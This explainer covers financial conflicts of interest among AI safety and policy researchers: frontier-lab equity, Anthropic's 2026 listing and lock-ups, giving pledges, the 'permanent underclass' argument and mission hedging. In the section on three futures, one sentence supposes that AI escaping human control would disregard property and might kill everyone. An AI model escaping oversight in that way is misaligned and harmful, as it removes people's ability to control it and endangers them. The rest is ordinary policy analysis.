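# Financial Conflicts of Interest Among AI Safety and Policy Researchers

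## What is a financial conflict of interest in AI safety and policy work?

AI safety and policy researchers assess how dangerous artificial intelligence is, or advise companies and governments on how to control it. They have a financial conflict of interest when they could gain or lose money depending on what they conclude or recommend. The money may come from shares in an AI company, a salary, a donor, or a job they hope to get. Such conflicts are hard to avoid because the companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier labs (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), employ many of the people who know those models best.

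Suppose a frontier lab employee tests a new model before its release, and the lab pays her partly in shares. Her results are worrying but ambiguous, and her colleagues want to know whether the release can go ahead. If she says no, the company may lose months of sales to a rival and her shares will probably lose value. In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Scholl (2024) argued that nearly all AI company staff are in roughly this position, including those who decide whether new models are safe to build and release.

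Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under this policy, in-house experts assess the dangers and draft a risk report. The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. They share the report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Trust as consisting of "financially disinterested trustees". When Anthropic sends a report to outside reviewers, it requires that they have no financial interest in the company, and no relatives, romantic partners or housemates working there. The drafting procedure contains no such condition for Anthropic's own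 staff, so the company treats a financial stake as normal for them.

### Primary and secondary interests

The idea of a conflict of interest comes from fiduciary law, the rules for people such as trustees who must act on someone else's behalf. Medicine took it up in earnest in the 1980s, as doctors' ties to drug companies drew attention, and most of the careful definitions are medical. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) distinguished a professional's primary interest from their secondary interest. The primary interest is whatever the job exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the integrity of research. The secondary interest is something else the professional wants, typically money. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which the secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgements about the primary one.

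In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine adopted a close variant. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of the committee's report published by the National Academies, defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of such influence. The shift from a tendency to a risk is small, but it makes the term easier to apply to AI, where few people have measured how professionals respond to their stakes. For the employee in the example, the primary interest is an accurate account of the model's dangers, and the secondary interest is the value of her shares. For someone advising a legislature, the primary interest is the public's interest.

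Under this definition, a conflict exists whether or not the money sways anyone. Saying that a researcher has a conflict describes their situation and does not accuse them of misconduct, though the committee noted that physicians and researchers sometimes take offence at the label. The committee also rejected the common contrast between "actual" and "perceived" conflicts, because the concept is defined from the viewpoint of people who cannot know what the decision-maker is thinking.

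When somebody points out a conflict, the person concerned often replies "I would never let money influence me" or "judge my decision, not my finances". The committee answered the first reply by noting that outsiders usually cannot establish motives, that a serious attempt to do so would be slow and intrusive, and that money may influence people without their being aware of it. The second reply is hard to accept because most people affected by a professional decision cannot assess it, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. This problem seems to apply strongly to AI. Few people outside a lab can repeat its tests on an unreleased model, and if a judgement that the model is safe turns out to be wrong, the model may already be in use.

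Secondary interests such as pay, recognition and security are usually legitimate. The committee concentrated on money because it is easier to count and regulate, and did not claim that money corrupts more than ambition or friendship does. It also set aside conflicts of obligation, in which two duties conflict. For example, a lab employee who has promised confidentiality but thinks the public ought to know about a danger has a conflict of obligation even if she owns no shares.

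### Five kinds of conflict

The financial conflicts in AI safety and policy work fall into five kinds:

- Equity already held, meaning ownership of part of a company. An evaluator owns shares in the lab whose model she is testing.
- Salary. A safety researcher with no shares depends for his pay on managers who want the model released.
- Hope of a future job. A think-tank analyst is writing about a lab to which she plans to apply next year.
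- Dependence on a donor whose wealth comes from AI. A nonprofit that criticises labs lives on gifts from people who own shares in one.
- Family or social ties. A policy researcher's husband is an executive at a lab.

This definition is broad because financial interests differ a good deal in size and in how easily a person can get rid of them, and leaving some kinds out would hide those differences. A legal objection to broad definitions is that they increase the number of situations that count as conflicts and confuse the analysis. The objection has some merit, because almost everyone has a salary, and a term that covers everyone doesn't help tell people apart.

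Holden Karnofsky's case illustrates the last kind. Karnofsky helped lead Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and is married to Anthropic's president. When he moved to a think tank in 2024, Scholl suggested to him that he might be among the ten or so people who would personally lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether he was doing anything about it. Karnofsky replied in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that his wife did not currently plan to sell her full stake. He wrote that the decision was hers and that the shares had voting rights, so giving them up could affect how the company was governed. He also thought that selling would change little, because he could not claim impartiality while married to the company's president, "equity or no". He concluded that he had a significant conflict that "isn't going away".

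Giving shares to charity does not remove the conflict of interest either, but it changes who benefits. An Anthropic employee who commented on Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charities, the most that the company would match. Such a donor no longer stands to profit from the pledged half, but the charities do, and the donor presumably cares about them.

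### Biased belief and diverging interests

A stake in a company can do harm in two ways that people often conflate. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out Claude's character. When a reader asked why he was comfortable accepting equity, he distinguished between the two kinds of harm.

One effect of a financial interest is to bias what its holder believes. The employee with the ambiguous test results wants to get the answer right, but she finds the reassuring reading a little more convincing because it is also the lucrative one, possibly without noticing. The other effect doesn't require any error. What is best for someone who holds equity may not be best for the world, which Carlsmith called "a more straightforward misalignment," and the holder may know this.

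Invented numbers can illustrate the second effect. Suppose a release would add $1 million to the value of an employee's shares, and she correctly estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that it would cause a disaster killing a million people. The expected toll is a thousand deaths, but in a world of eight billion people, her own chance of dying in the disaster is only about one in eight million. A purely selfish person would still favor the release, without holding any false beliefs about the risk.

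The gap narrows when the risk is human extinction, since the employee would die too. One reader of Carlsmith's post made roughly this point, saying that something has already gone wrong if a person cares more about money than about human survival. Another replied that AI risk is so hard to measure that it will seldom be obvious in a given case that survival is at stake, and that honourable people tend to rationalise when matters are that unclear. If that is right, bias is probably the larger worry for the worst risks, and diverging interests matter more for harms that would fall mainly on others.

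The difference also affects which remedies work. A second opinion or a better test can help a person with a biased belief, who would generally want it corrected, but better evidence will not change the behavior of a person who already knows the risk and prefers the money.

Carlsmith accepted the equity and the conflict "for now", citing what he could donate as well as his own security, freedom and family. He noted that refusing shares would not have removed every incentive, since an employee may also keep quiet to protect a cash salary.

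### How start-up pay works

How much a financial stake influences someone depends on its form and on when they can sell it. Young companies pay partly in equity because it saves cash and gives staff a reason to want the company to grow. At the large labs, equity may make up most of an employee's pay. One commenter on Scholl's post put it at about two-thirds for a mid-level engineer or researcher.

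Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a wealth adviser's guide for the company's staff, lists options, restricted stock units and shares as the forms their equity may take. An option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share once the employee has met certain conditions. When the share price falls, options lose proportionally more value than stock units. If an $80 share price fell by half, 10,000 stock units would drop from $800,000 to $400,000. Options on the same number of shares at a fixed price of $10 would drop from $700,000 to $300,000. Options at a fixed price of $60, which a later recruit might hold, would drop from $200,000 to nothing. Two colleagues can therefore have quite different amounts at stake in the same decision.

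Employees earn their equity gradually, commonly over about four years, in a process called vesting. Those who leave early normally forfeit the part that has not vested. An employee therefore has a conflict of interest before owning any equity. Carlsmith acknowledged that he would have this conflict while he waited, because staying would earn him shares.

Staff at a private company cannot sell their shares on an exchange, but the company may occasionally organise a tender offer, in which investors buy some of those shares. Selling this way does not always reduce the conflict of interest. According to the Anthropic employee who had pledged half, many colleagues who were able to sell early used the proceeds to exercise more of their options, for tax reasons and with later donations in mind, and so ended up with more of their wealth in the company.

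A stock market listing lets the public trade a company's shares and gives them a price anyone can watch. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 18 November 2026, when its employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity between them (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed two days later at $88.30, a fall of about a fifth.

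Even then, insiders usually cannot sell everything at once, because they have signed lock-up agreements that bar sales for a set period. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the company's timetable. Directors and officers other than the founders, and current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Further blocks, held by a wider group, can be sold from four dates between 15 December and 2 February. A much larger block can be sold after the company's full-year results, and the rest in stages over the next year.

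The lock-up matters for conflicts of interest because it rules out the simplest remedy, which is selling the shares. While it lasts, an evaluator who wants to sell her stake has to keep the restricted part, and her advice in January may affect the price she gets in February. Once the lock-up ends, she can choose to keep the shares, though she sometimes loses money by doing so. The chipmaker Cerebras listed about six months before Anthropic, and The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes a sharp fall in its shares since then, which lost money for staff who kept them. Listed companies also tend to let staff sell only during certain trading windows, and insider-trading law would generally forbid an evaluator to sell based on an unpublished finding that would move the price.

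### Who employs these researchers

Frontier labs employ safety researchers, who study how to make AI systems safe or measure their dangers, and policy staff, who deal with governments. These employees' conflicts come mainly from equity and salary. Nonprofits do similar technical work outside the labs and depend on donors. Universities pay their researchers' salaries, but the researchers may also take grants from companies or consult for them. Think tanks such as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and specialist institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), study how to govern the technology, largely with donated money. Governments have set up institutes to test models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and their staff may later look for work in the industry.

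People often move between these employers. For years philanthropy funded much of the field, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was a leading source. It had close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. When Carlsmith joined in 2019, it was setting up a team to work out how soon transformative AI might arrive and how badly it might go. The team's researchers spent years on questions that few others had the time or money to pursue, which gave them expertise the labs would later want.

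The funder's staff also began to work on what the labs should do. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) announced that he would explore safety standards, which are documented expectations that labs would not build or deploy systems that pose too much risk. He planned to help the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, write standards that major labs were likely to adopt. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Policies of this type later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Luke Muehlhauser, another Open Philanthropy employee, sat on Anthropic's board until he resigned over a conflict with his employer's policy advocacy. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic.

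A critic complained in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser with roots in effective altruism, listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under "AI Safety". The critic also said that some of the lab jobs it promoted looked more like lobbying or engineering support.

Such moves can have reasons unrelated to money. Carlsmith wanted to see how the methods he had been writing about would work in practice, and to be near the people most likely to use them. He acknowledged that Anthropic may be hiring too much of the field's talent, and that this could make people less willing to criticise the company, but he joined because he thought it was a better place to do the particular work he wanted to do.

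## How much money is at stake, and who holds it?

The largest publicly documented holdings are in Anthropic, which had to disclose its main owners before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. After the listing, each of its seven co-founders held shares worth about $20 billion. Two of them lead research that bears directly on safety and policy. Chris Olah leads interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, and Jack Clark runs the Anthropic Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. Much less is public about individual holdings at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

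### Anthropic's value in 2026

In mid-February investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that less than two weeks later, the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares through a tender offer. Buyers reportedly struggled to find sellers, apparently because many staff thought the company was worth more.

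By May, Anthropic had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. In *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, Lichtenberg (2026) puts the price investors paid at $58.90 a share, adjusted for a later ten-for-one split.

Anthropic priced its public offering at $83 a share on 18 November. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17 the next day, their first day of trading, and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November. In its closing announcement, Anthropic (2026) put the proceeds of the offering at $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the offering price.

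The share price fell by about 10 percent between the first day's close and 23 November, and this is the fall that matters to someone who owns a fixed number of shares. Press reports of the company's total value make the fall look worse. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) put the value at about $1.76 trillion at the first day's close and closer to $1 trillion later in the month, but the two figures appear to use different share counts. MarketWatch found about 13.4 billion existing shares in the prospectus, which at $97.17 each are worth $1.3 trillion. The $1.76 trillion figure requires about 18.1 billion shares. This is the "fully diluted" count, which adds shares the company has promised or may have to issue, such as those behind staff options, stock units and Amazon's convertible notes.

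### The founders' shares

Anthropic's filing listed between 232 million and 244 million shares for each of seven co-founders at the end of September. Lichtenberg calculated that each held about 1.4 percent of the fully diluted company, or about 10 percent together. The seven do not include Benjamin Mann, who has been at Anthropic from the start and is often called a co-founder, and the filing does not disclose his stake.

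Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, for $280 million. The number was probably chosen to raise $250 million each, which is what the shares would have brought at $74, the midpoint of the company's first proposed price range. The founders kept nearly all their other shares. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, valued the seven remaining stakes at roughly $142 billion in total, at a share price of about $85. Amazon and Google together held more than twice as much.

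The filing also gives new figures for Holden Karnofsky, who, according to Transformer, led the development of the February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. His wife, Anthropic president Daniela Amodei, held shares worth about $21 billion at the price of 23 November. Her total included about 264,500 of his options and stock units, worth at most $23 million at that price, before the cost of exercising the options. The count covers only what he could own within 60 days, so his full grant may be larger. Either way, his stake is tiny beside his wife's, and a rule that applied only to employees' personal equity would miss nearly all of the household's interest.

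Karnofsky earlier argued against selling partly because the shares carried votes. That argument is now weaker for the founders. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, held by a company the founders own, that has no financial value but carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust still elects the majority of the board. Unless the founders' private agreement ties membership to shareholdings, a founder could sell a lot of ordinary stock without losing influence over the special share's votes.

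### The employees' shares

Anthropic employees reportedly held $232 billion at the listing, an average of about $46 million each based on Nolan's headcount of more than 5,000. If that total includes the founders, who held about $140 billion at the offering price, the average for everyone else is about $18 million. A typical safety researcher's holdings could be far from either average, because early recruits received their shares when the company was worth much less.

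Two employees judging the same model might have very different amounts at stake, depending on when they joined. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. At the offering price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, some 24 times as much. An employee granted $1 million of stock units in March 2025 might have held somewhat less than $24 million by the listing, because each holder's percentage shrinks when a company issues new shares (dilution). A colleague granted the same amount at the May 2026 price would have had about $1.4 million.

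Most of this wealth is still in unsold shares. The 315 million shares that staff and some other insiders could sell on the first day were worth about $31 billion at that day's close, five times the limit of February's tender offer. Canelakes reported that most holders face restrictions of up to 180 days on the rest, and the founders up to 365, though earlier release is possible after certain financial results. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the restrictions prevent many employees from selling or giving away most of their shares until spring 2027.

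### The founders' 80 percent pledge

All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth or, according to more recent reports, of their Anthropic equity. Early estimates of the pledges' value relied on Forbes's calculation that each founder owned about 1.8 percent of the company. At the February valuation of $380 billion, that stake is worth about $6.8 billion, which makes each pledge worth about $5.5 billion and all seven about $38 billion.

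The same percentage would be worth $101 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion and $177 billion at $1.76 trillion. The second estimate is too high because $1.76 trillion is a fully diluted valuation, and a founder's 240 million or so shares are about 1.8 percent of the existing shares but only about 1.3 percent of the fully diluted count after the listing. The table compares the simple estimate with one based on the number of shares the founders hold.

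| Valuation | Seven pledges, at 1.8% per founder | Seven pledges, from share counts |
|---|---|---|
| $380 billion (February round) | $38 billion | – |
| $965 billion (May round, $58.90 a share) | $97 billion | $79 billion |
| $1.5 trillion (offering price, $83) | $151 billion | $112 billion |
| $1.76 trillion (first close, $97.17) | $177 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion (existing shares only, about $75) | $101 billion | $100 billion |

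The May and offering-price figures in the last column agree with published ones. Sataua (2026) used the May price in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, and Pollard valued the pledges at $112 billion at the offering price. On 23 November they were worth about $117 billion, nearly thirty times what Coefficient Giving had given away in total by early 2026, based on Transformer's comparison.

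A founder with $20 billion who keeps the pledge will still have $4 billion. If the share price falls by a tenth, the founder personally loses $400 million and the intended charities lose $1.6 billion.

People who study philanthropy disagree somewhat about whether the money will arrive. David Callahan, who founded the publication Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend to give modestly or not at all in the early years, partly because they are busy, but he expected Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, mostly expected the same of the company's employees. Another critic, the philosopher Émile Torres, pointed to "value drift", in which people's commitments weaken over time, and said it had already happened to leading figures in the movement. None of this is strong evidence about these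 seven people, and the lock-up has given them little opportunity to show what they will do.

### The employee match

Anthropic also matches its employees' pledges, contributing three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for every share pledged by newer staff. According to one employee, longer-serving staff can have up to 50 percent of their equity matched, and newer staff up to 25 percent.

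Suppose an early employee holds $10 million of shares and pledges the maximum to charity. She gives $5 million and the company adds $15 million, so her charities receive $20 million and she keeps $5 million before tax. A later recruit with the same holding gives $2.5 million, the company adds another $2.5 million, and he keeps $7.5 million. Because the match comes in shares, its value moves with the share price. For the early employee, a 10 percent rise adds $500,000 to the shares she kept and $2 million to those given to causes she chose. If she cares a lot about those causes, the match gives her a stronger interest in a high share price, even though she has given away half her shares.

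About half of the staff take part. Canelakes cited an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares. Those totals imply that roughly $15 billion of the pledges qualify for the 3:1 match and $8 billion for the 1:1 match. If nobody pledged more than the company would match, the participants held at least $62 billion of equity between them. This is a rough lower bound built on a journalist's estimate, but it suggests that the very large totals reported for employee wealth are plausible.

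The match costs other shareholders money because the company is giving away part of what they own. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic had shown prospective investors a large non-cash expense related to its giving.

### Which promises are binding

Anthropic has also announced a Public Benefit Fund, separate from its founders' and employees' giving, that would receive 5 percent of the company's shares (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offering price, which would mean the board could first add shares at a price of about $124.50 a share. The company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

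These promises differ a good deal in how firmly they hold. The values below use the price of 23 November.

| Promise | Approximate value | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% pledge | $117 billion | No. The filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent |
| Employees' matched pledges | $21 billion | Yes, according to an employee who made one |
| Company match | $49 billion | The terms are in plan documents filed with the regulator |
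| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has transferred the shares, but to a company it wholly owns |
| Further 2% additions to the fund | Depends on growth | No. They are at the board's discretion |

Some staff have made a separate pledge, also not legally binding, through Giving What We Can to donate at least 10 percent of their income to effective charities. They include Jack Clark, Amanda Askell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

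A donor who gives shares to a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity, cannot take them back but can recommend where the money should go. Lichtenberg noted that 4.6 million of the shares listed under Dario Amodei's name were already in such funds. They were worth about $400 million on 23 November, a little under 2 percent of his listed total. He no longer owns them, though he still votes them. Recipient charities may still have to wait for the money, because US law sets no minimum annual payout for donor-advised funds. The Public Benefit Fund has no announced timetable.

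### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI is similar in size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) put OpenAI's latest private valuation target at $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier target. A target is what a company hopes investors will accept, so it is weaker evidence than a market price. OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, and private companies need not publish a table of owners like Anthropic's. In the autumn of 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of stock, slightly more than the limit of Anthropic's February offer. They therefore held at least that much before the sale, but the total could be many times larger.

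Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and its staff receive Alphabet stock. Alphabet earns most of its money from other businesses, so a delay to one AI model would probably affect a DeepMind researcher's wealth less than the same delay would affect an Anthropic researcher's. Alphabet shares are also much easier to sell than Anthropic's, because they have long traded publicly. Google owns a large stake in Anthropic, so a DeepMind researcher also has a small indirect interest in a competitor.

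### Pay inside and outside the labs

Figures for ordinary pay are less exact than the share counts. In 2025 Anthropic advertised jobs in alignment research (work on making models behave as intended) at salaries from about $315,000 a year, excluding equity. An anonymous commenter on Scholl's post estimated that equity makes up two-thirds of total pay for mid-level staff. If that is true of these jobs, total pay would be around $950,000. But this relies on one person's estimate, which may not apply to a given job, so the total could easily be wrong by several hundred thousand dollars.

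The UK AI Security Institute advertised research posts in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000, including an allowance for technical skills. These are published government pay bands, so they are good evidence of what its researchers receive. At $1.30 to the pound, the top of the range is about $190,000, or a fifth of the estimate for the lab.

METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, pays much better than government, and its advertised salaries in 2025 overlapped with the cash part of lab pay. As a rough guide, American universities typically pay a new assistant professor of computer science somewhat more than $100,000 for a nine-month year, and think tanks tend to pay closer to what universities pay than to what labs pay.

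None of these outside employers can offer shares that might multiply in value. On the estimate above, a lab researcher would receive about $630,000 a year in equity. If that year's grant had been made in May as stock units priced at $58.90, it would have been worth about $940,000 on 23 November, a gain roughly equal to another year's salary.

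## Does concern about AI's future lead people to build it or invest in it?

People who worry about AI usually expect it to become very powerful, which also gives them a reason to invest in it. Some safety researchers and forecasters have gone on to invest in, found or join AI companies. They may have done so for money, but they may also have come to think the danger is small, or believe they can steer the technology better as owners or insiders than as critics.

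### Why capital might matter more after AGI

An argument that spread among AI researchers from late 2024 gives people a selfish reason to acquire capital before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI is AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people can. Capital here means factories, data centres and software, as well as the money that can pay for them. The argument assumes that AI will do most paid work better and more cheaply than people, and goes on in five steps:

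1. AI substitutes for labour. An employer can pay for computing power instead of hiring someone, so most people's work loses its market value.
2. Money then buys results directly. Today a rich person with a plan still has to find talented people, who are rare, hard to recognise and often more attached to their own projects than to a salary. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX still dominates. If the best engineer is an AI, anyone who can pay for the computers can run thousands of copies.
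3. People without capital lose their leverage. Workers can strike, and governments have had reasons to educate them and keep them content, because a country's wealth and military strength depended on them. Those reasons weaken when machines do the work.
4. Few newcomers catch up. A gifted founder with no money can sometimes beat a rich competitor today, but not when the competitor can buy more talent than any person has.
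5. Governments do not undo the difference. Large falls in inequality have mostly followed wars, revolutions, collapsing states or plagues, and seldom a deliberate political choice.

People who hold capital during the transition therefore keep a lasting advantage, and perhaps their children do too. Even if a government paid everyone a comfortable basic income, hardly anyone might be able to change their position in society.

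If the starting assumption holds, the second step is hard to dispute, because software is cheap to copy. The fifth step is weaker, since no government has yet faced an electorate mostly out of work. The argument also depends on governments continuing to enforce today's property claims.

### The "permanent underclass"

In Silicon Valley this argument became a slogan and then career advice. People without capital when AI replaces labour will supposedly form a "permanent underclass", unable to earn their way out. The advice is to make as much money as possible in the few years left, for example by joining a frontier lab and taking its shares.

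The idea adds a private reason for a safety researcher to choose a lab over a nonprofit, and that reason gets stronger the sooner she expects AGI. Someone who expects it in three years may feel that this is her last chance to save, whereas someone who expects it in forty has a whole career. The researchers most alarmed about the speed of AI may therefore feel the strongest pull towards owning a stake in it.

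The evidence that people act on the idea is anecdotal and comes mostly from bloggers describing their acquaintances. The advice also doesn't follow from the argument. Some people who accept all five steps reach the opposite conclusion. They think that if individual effort will soon lose most of its power to change the world, these are the best years to attempt something ambitious, and that taking a job mainly for the savings wastes them.

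### What shares would be worth in three futures

If AI escapes human control, shares will probably be worthless, because the AI would have little reason to honour people's property claims and might kill everyone. Someone who speeds up AI development to earn shares also makes this loss of control slightly more likely.

In a second future, AI creates enormous wealth and people share it widely, so those who own no stock also live well. The blogger Scott Alexander made this case to anxious, well-off people in *Open Thread 415* in January 2026. If the economy grows a hundredfold, he wrote, $25,000 in the stock market today becomes $2.5 million. Charity and government would then need to redistribute only about 1 percent of all wealth to keep people with no savings as well off as they are now. In the US, charity already redistributes about 2 percent of income and government about 25 percent.

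Alexander assumes that existing shareholders' wealth grows as fast as the economy, but new companies might capture much of the growth. Very fast growth could also raise interest rates enough to push share prices down, as the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024. But even if the shares grew only a tenth as much as Alexander assumes, the $25,000 would still become $250,000.

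Alexander acknowledged that people in the first industries AI takes over may have a very bad time before the growth arrives, possibly for longer than their savings last. He also thought an enormous fortune might bring real power, but doubted that going from a six-figure fortune to an eight-figure one would bring much more than pride. He didn't think anyone needed a job at an AI company either, because employees' advantage over others is their company's stock, and outsiders can buy shares in Google. Since November they have also been able to buy shares in Anthropic. This last reply is only partly convincing, because an outsider needs savings to buy shares, while a lab employee may receive several hundred thousand dollars' worth every year as pay.

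Holding shares would be very valuable only in a third future, where people keep control of AI, today's owners keep what they have, and governments redistribute little. Shares would then bring comfort, status and perhaps political influence, and an early lab employee might be secure for life. Critics of the advice doubt that this arrangement would last.

One of their replies is based on the fall of the western Roman Empire. Rome's senatorial landowners ran large estates with slave labour and outcompeted free smallholders, many of whom fell into debt and became tenants. Later emperors bound tenants to the land by law, creating something close to a permanent underclass. But the senators depended on soldiers to enforce the order that made them rich, and by the eighth century military elites had largely replaced them as the ruling class. Owners of AI companies would similarly depend on the AI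 systems, or on whoever commands them. New and insecure rulers may also see wealthy people as threats. The Roman dictator Sulla, for example, had rich opponents killed and seized their property.

The analogy has a weakness as career advice because senatorial families kept their position for centuries, longer than most people need an investment to last. The argument is stronger if AI causes a comparable upheaval within a few years.

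The programmer Fernando Borretti gave an economic version of the reply in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*. Governments that seize property today tend to become poorer, because people stop working and investing when they expect to lose the proceeds. Obedient AI systems would keep working whoever owned them. A government at war could therefore seize every AI company without losing output, and the former owners would have no army or economic role with which to resist. Borretti thought machines would eventually replace the government as well. He said his argument depends on his belief that the rich have little political power of their own, and many people would dispute that.

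Shares can still be a reasonable bet for a purely selfish person. One researcher's choice of job hardly changes the odds of a catastrophe, but she keeps her shares whatever anyone else does. Many people could therefore follow the advice even though each would prefer that nobody did, because together they would speed up a technology they fear.

### Mission hedging

Someone who doesn't want to be rich may also have a reason to buy AI shares. In a 2019 paper, *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, the economist Brigitte Roth Tran asked how a charitable foundation should invest its endowment when it objects to what certain companies do. A climate charity, for example, could sell its oil shares, invest as if it had no mission, or buy more oil shares than an ordinary investor would. Roth Tran showed that buying more can be the best choice, a strategy she called mission hedging. Emissions are probably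 rising when oil companies prosper, so the charity would have more money at times when there is more work for it to do.

The same reasoning applies to a donor who worries about AI. Suppose she has $10 million and thinks that fast and slow progress are equally likely. An ordinary portfolio will be worth $10 million either way. A portfolio of AI shares will be worth $15 million if progress is fast and $5 million if it is slow, which also averages $10 million. But suppose that a dollar spent on safety does three units of good if progress is fast and one if it is slow. Spending the ordinary portfolio on safety would then do 30 million units of good in the fast case and 10 million in the slow case, an average of 20 million. Spending the AI portfolio would do 45 million and 5 million, an average of 25 million.

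In general, if W is the donor's wealth and m is the good that each dollar does, the expected good is

E[W × m] = E[W] × E[m] + Cov(W, m).

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the donor tends to be richer in situations where money does more good. In the example, it accounts for the extra 5 million units.

The strategy depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI. If progress is very fast, there may be no time left to spend the money, or there may be so many newly rich donors that they run out of good projects to fund. AI shares can also crash while the technology keeps improving, leaving the donor with less money to address the same problem. Buying the shares could also speed up AI by making it cheaper for companies to raise capital, though a small investor's effect on a large listed company is probably negligible.

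Mission hedging also gives the donor the same conflict of interest as an ordinary shareholder. Suppose she advises a government on whether to delay new models. A delay would probably lower the value of her shares and shrink her charitable budget. In theory she should accept this loss, since she bought the shares to have more money if AI became dangerous, and a delay makes that less likely. But she would see the loss at once, while the benefit might be avoiding a disaster that nobody can show would have happened.

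Other people also find it hard to tell a mission hedger from someone who simply wants to get rich. The hedger can make the difference clearer by putting the shares in a donor-advised fund, though the causes she favours would still gain from a high share price. A donor who doesn't evaluate AI models or advise on policy can hedge with much less of a conflict.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund

Aschenbrenner started in effective altruism and AI safety and went on to run a large hedge fund that bets on AI. He co-founded the effective altruism group at Columbia University and then worked for the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed in a fraud. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He said he had shared a harmless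 planning document with outside researchers, and the real reason was a memo criticising the company's security.

Two months later Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting that AGI would arrive soon and warning of what was at stake if the US fell behind. He launched a hedge fund under the same name. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into…*, reported that the fund had grown to more than $1.5 billion and that Aschenbrenner had almost all his own wealth in it. He had also hired Carl Shulman, a forecaster with deep ties to the AI safety field, as director of research.

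Aschenbrenner gave his reasons to Patel when he launched the fund. He expected capital to matter a great deal in the decade after AGI, and thought an investor might make a hundred times their money if markets came to share his view. He also wanted independence, saying that most people who understood what was coming worked in labs or other positions where they couldn't speak freely. He hoped the firm would become a "brain trust" that could advise important people.

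He also described the fund as a personal hedge, since AGI would reduce the value of his intelligence, which he called his "real depreciating asset". A friend had joked that the fund protected him perfectly, because if AGI came, he would have turned his talent into capital in time, and if it didn't, he would still be young and clever. This applies the capital argument to one person's life, and it differs from mission hedging because the payout goes to him.

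Former colleagues disagreed about Aschenbrenner's motives. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman that some people worried about extinction "basically think he sold out". Another former OpenAI researcher thought that he either no longer took the danger seriously or was arguably being disingenuous. He could also fear the technology and still bet on its success, particularly if he thinks his bet makes little difference. Sholto Douglas, a friend who works at Anthropic, called the fund a "theory of change". On this view, people in finance take Aschenbrenner's predictions more seriously because he has bet his money on them.

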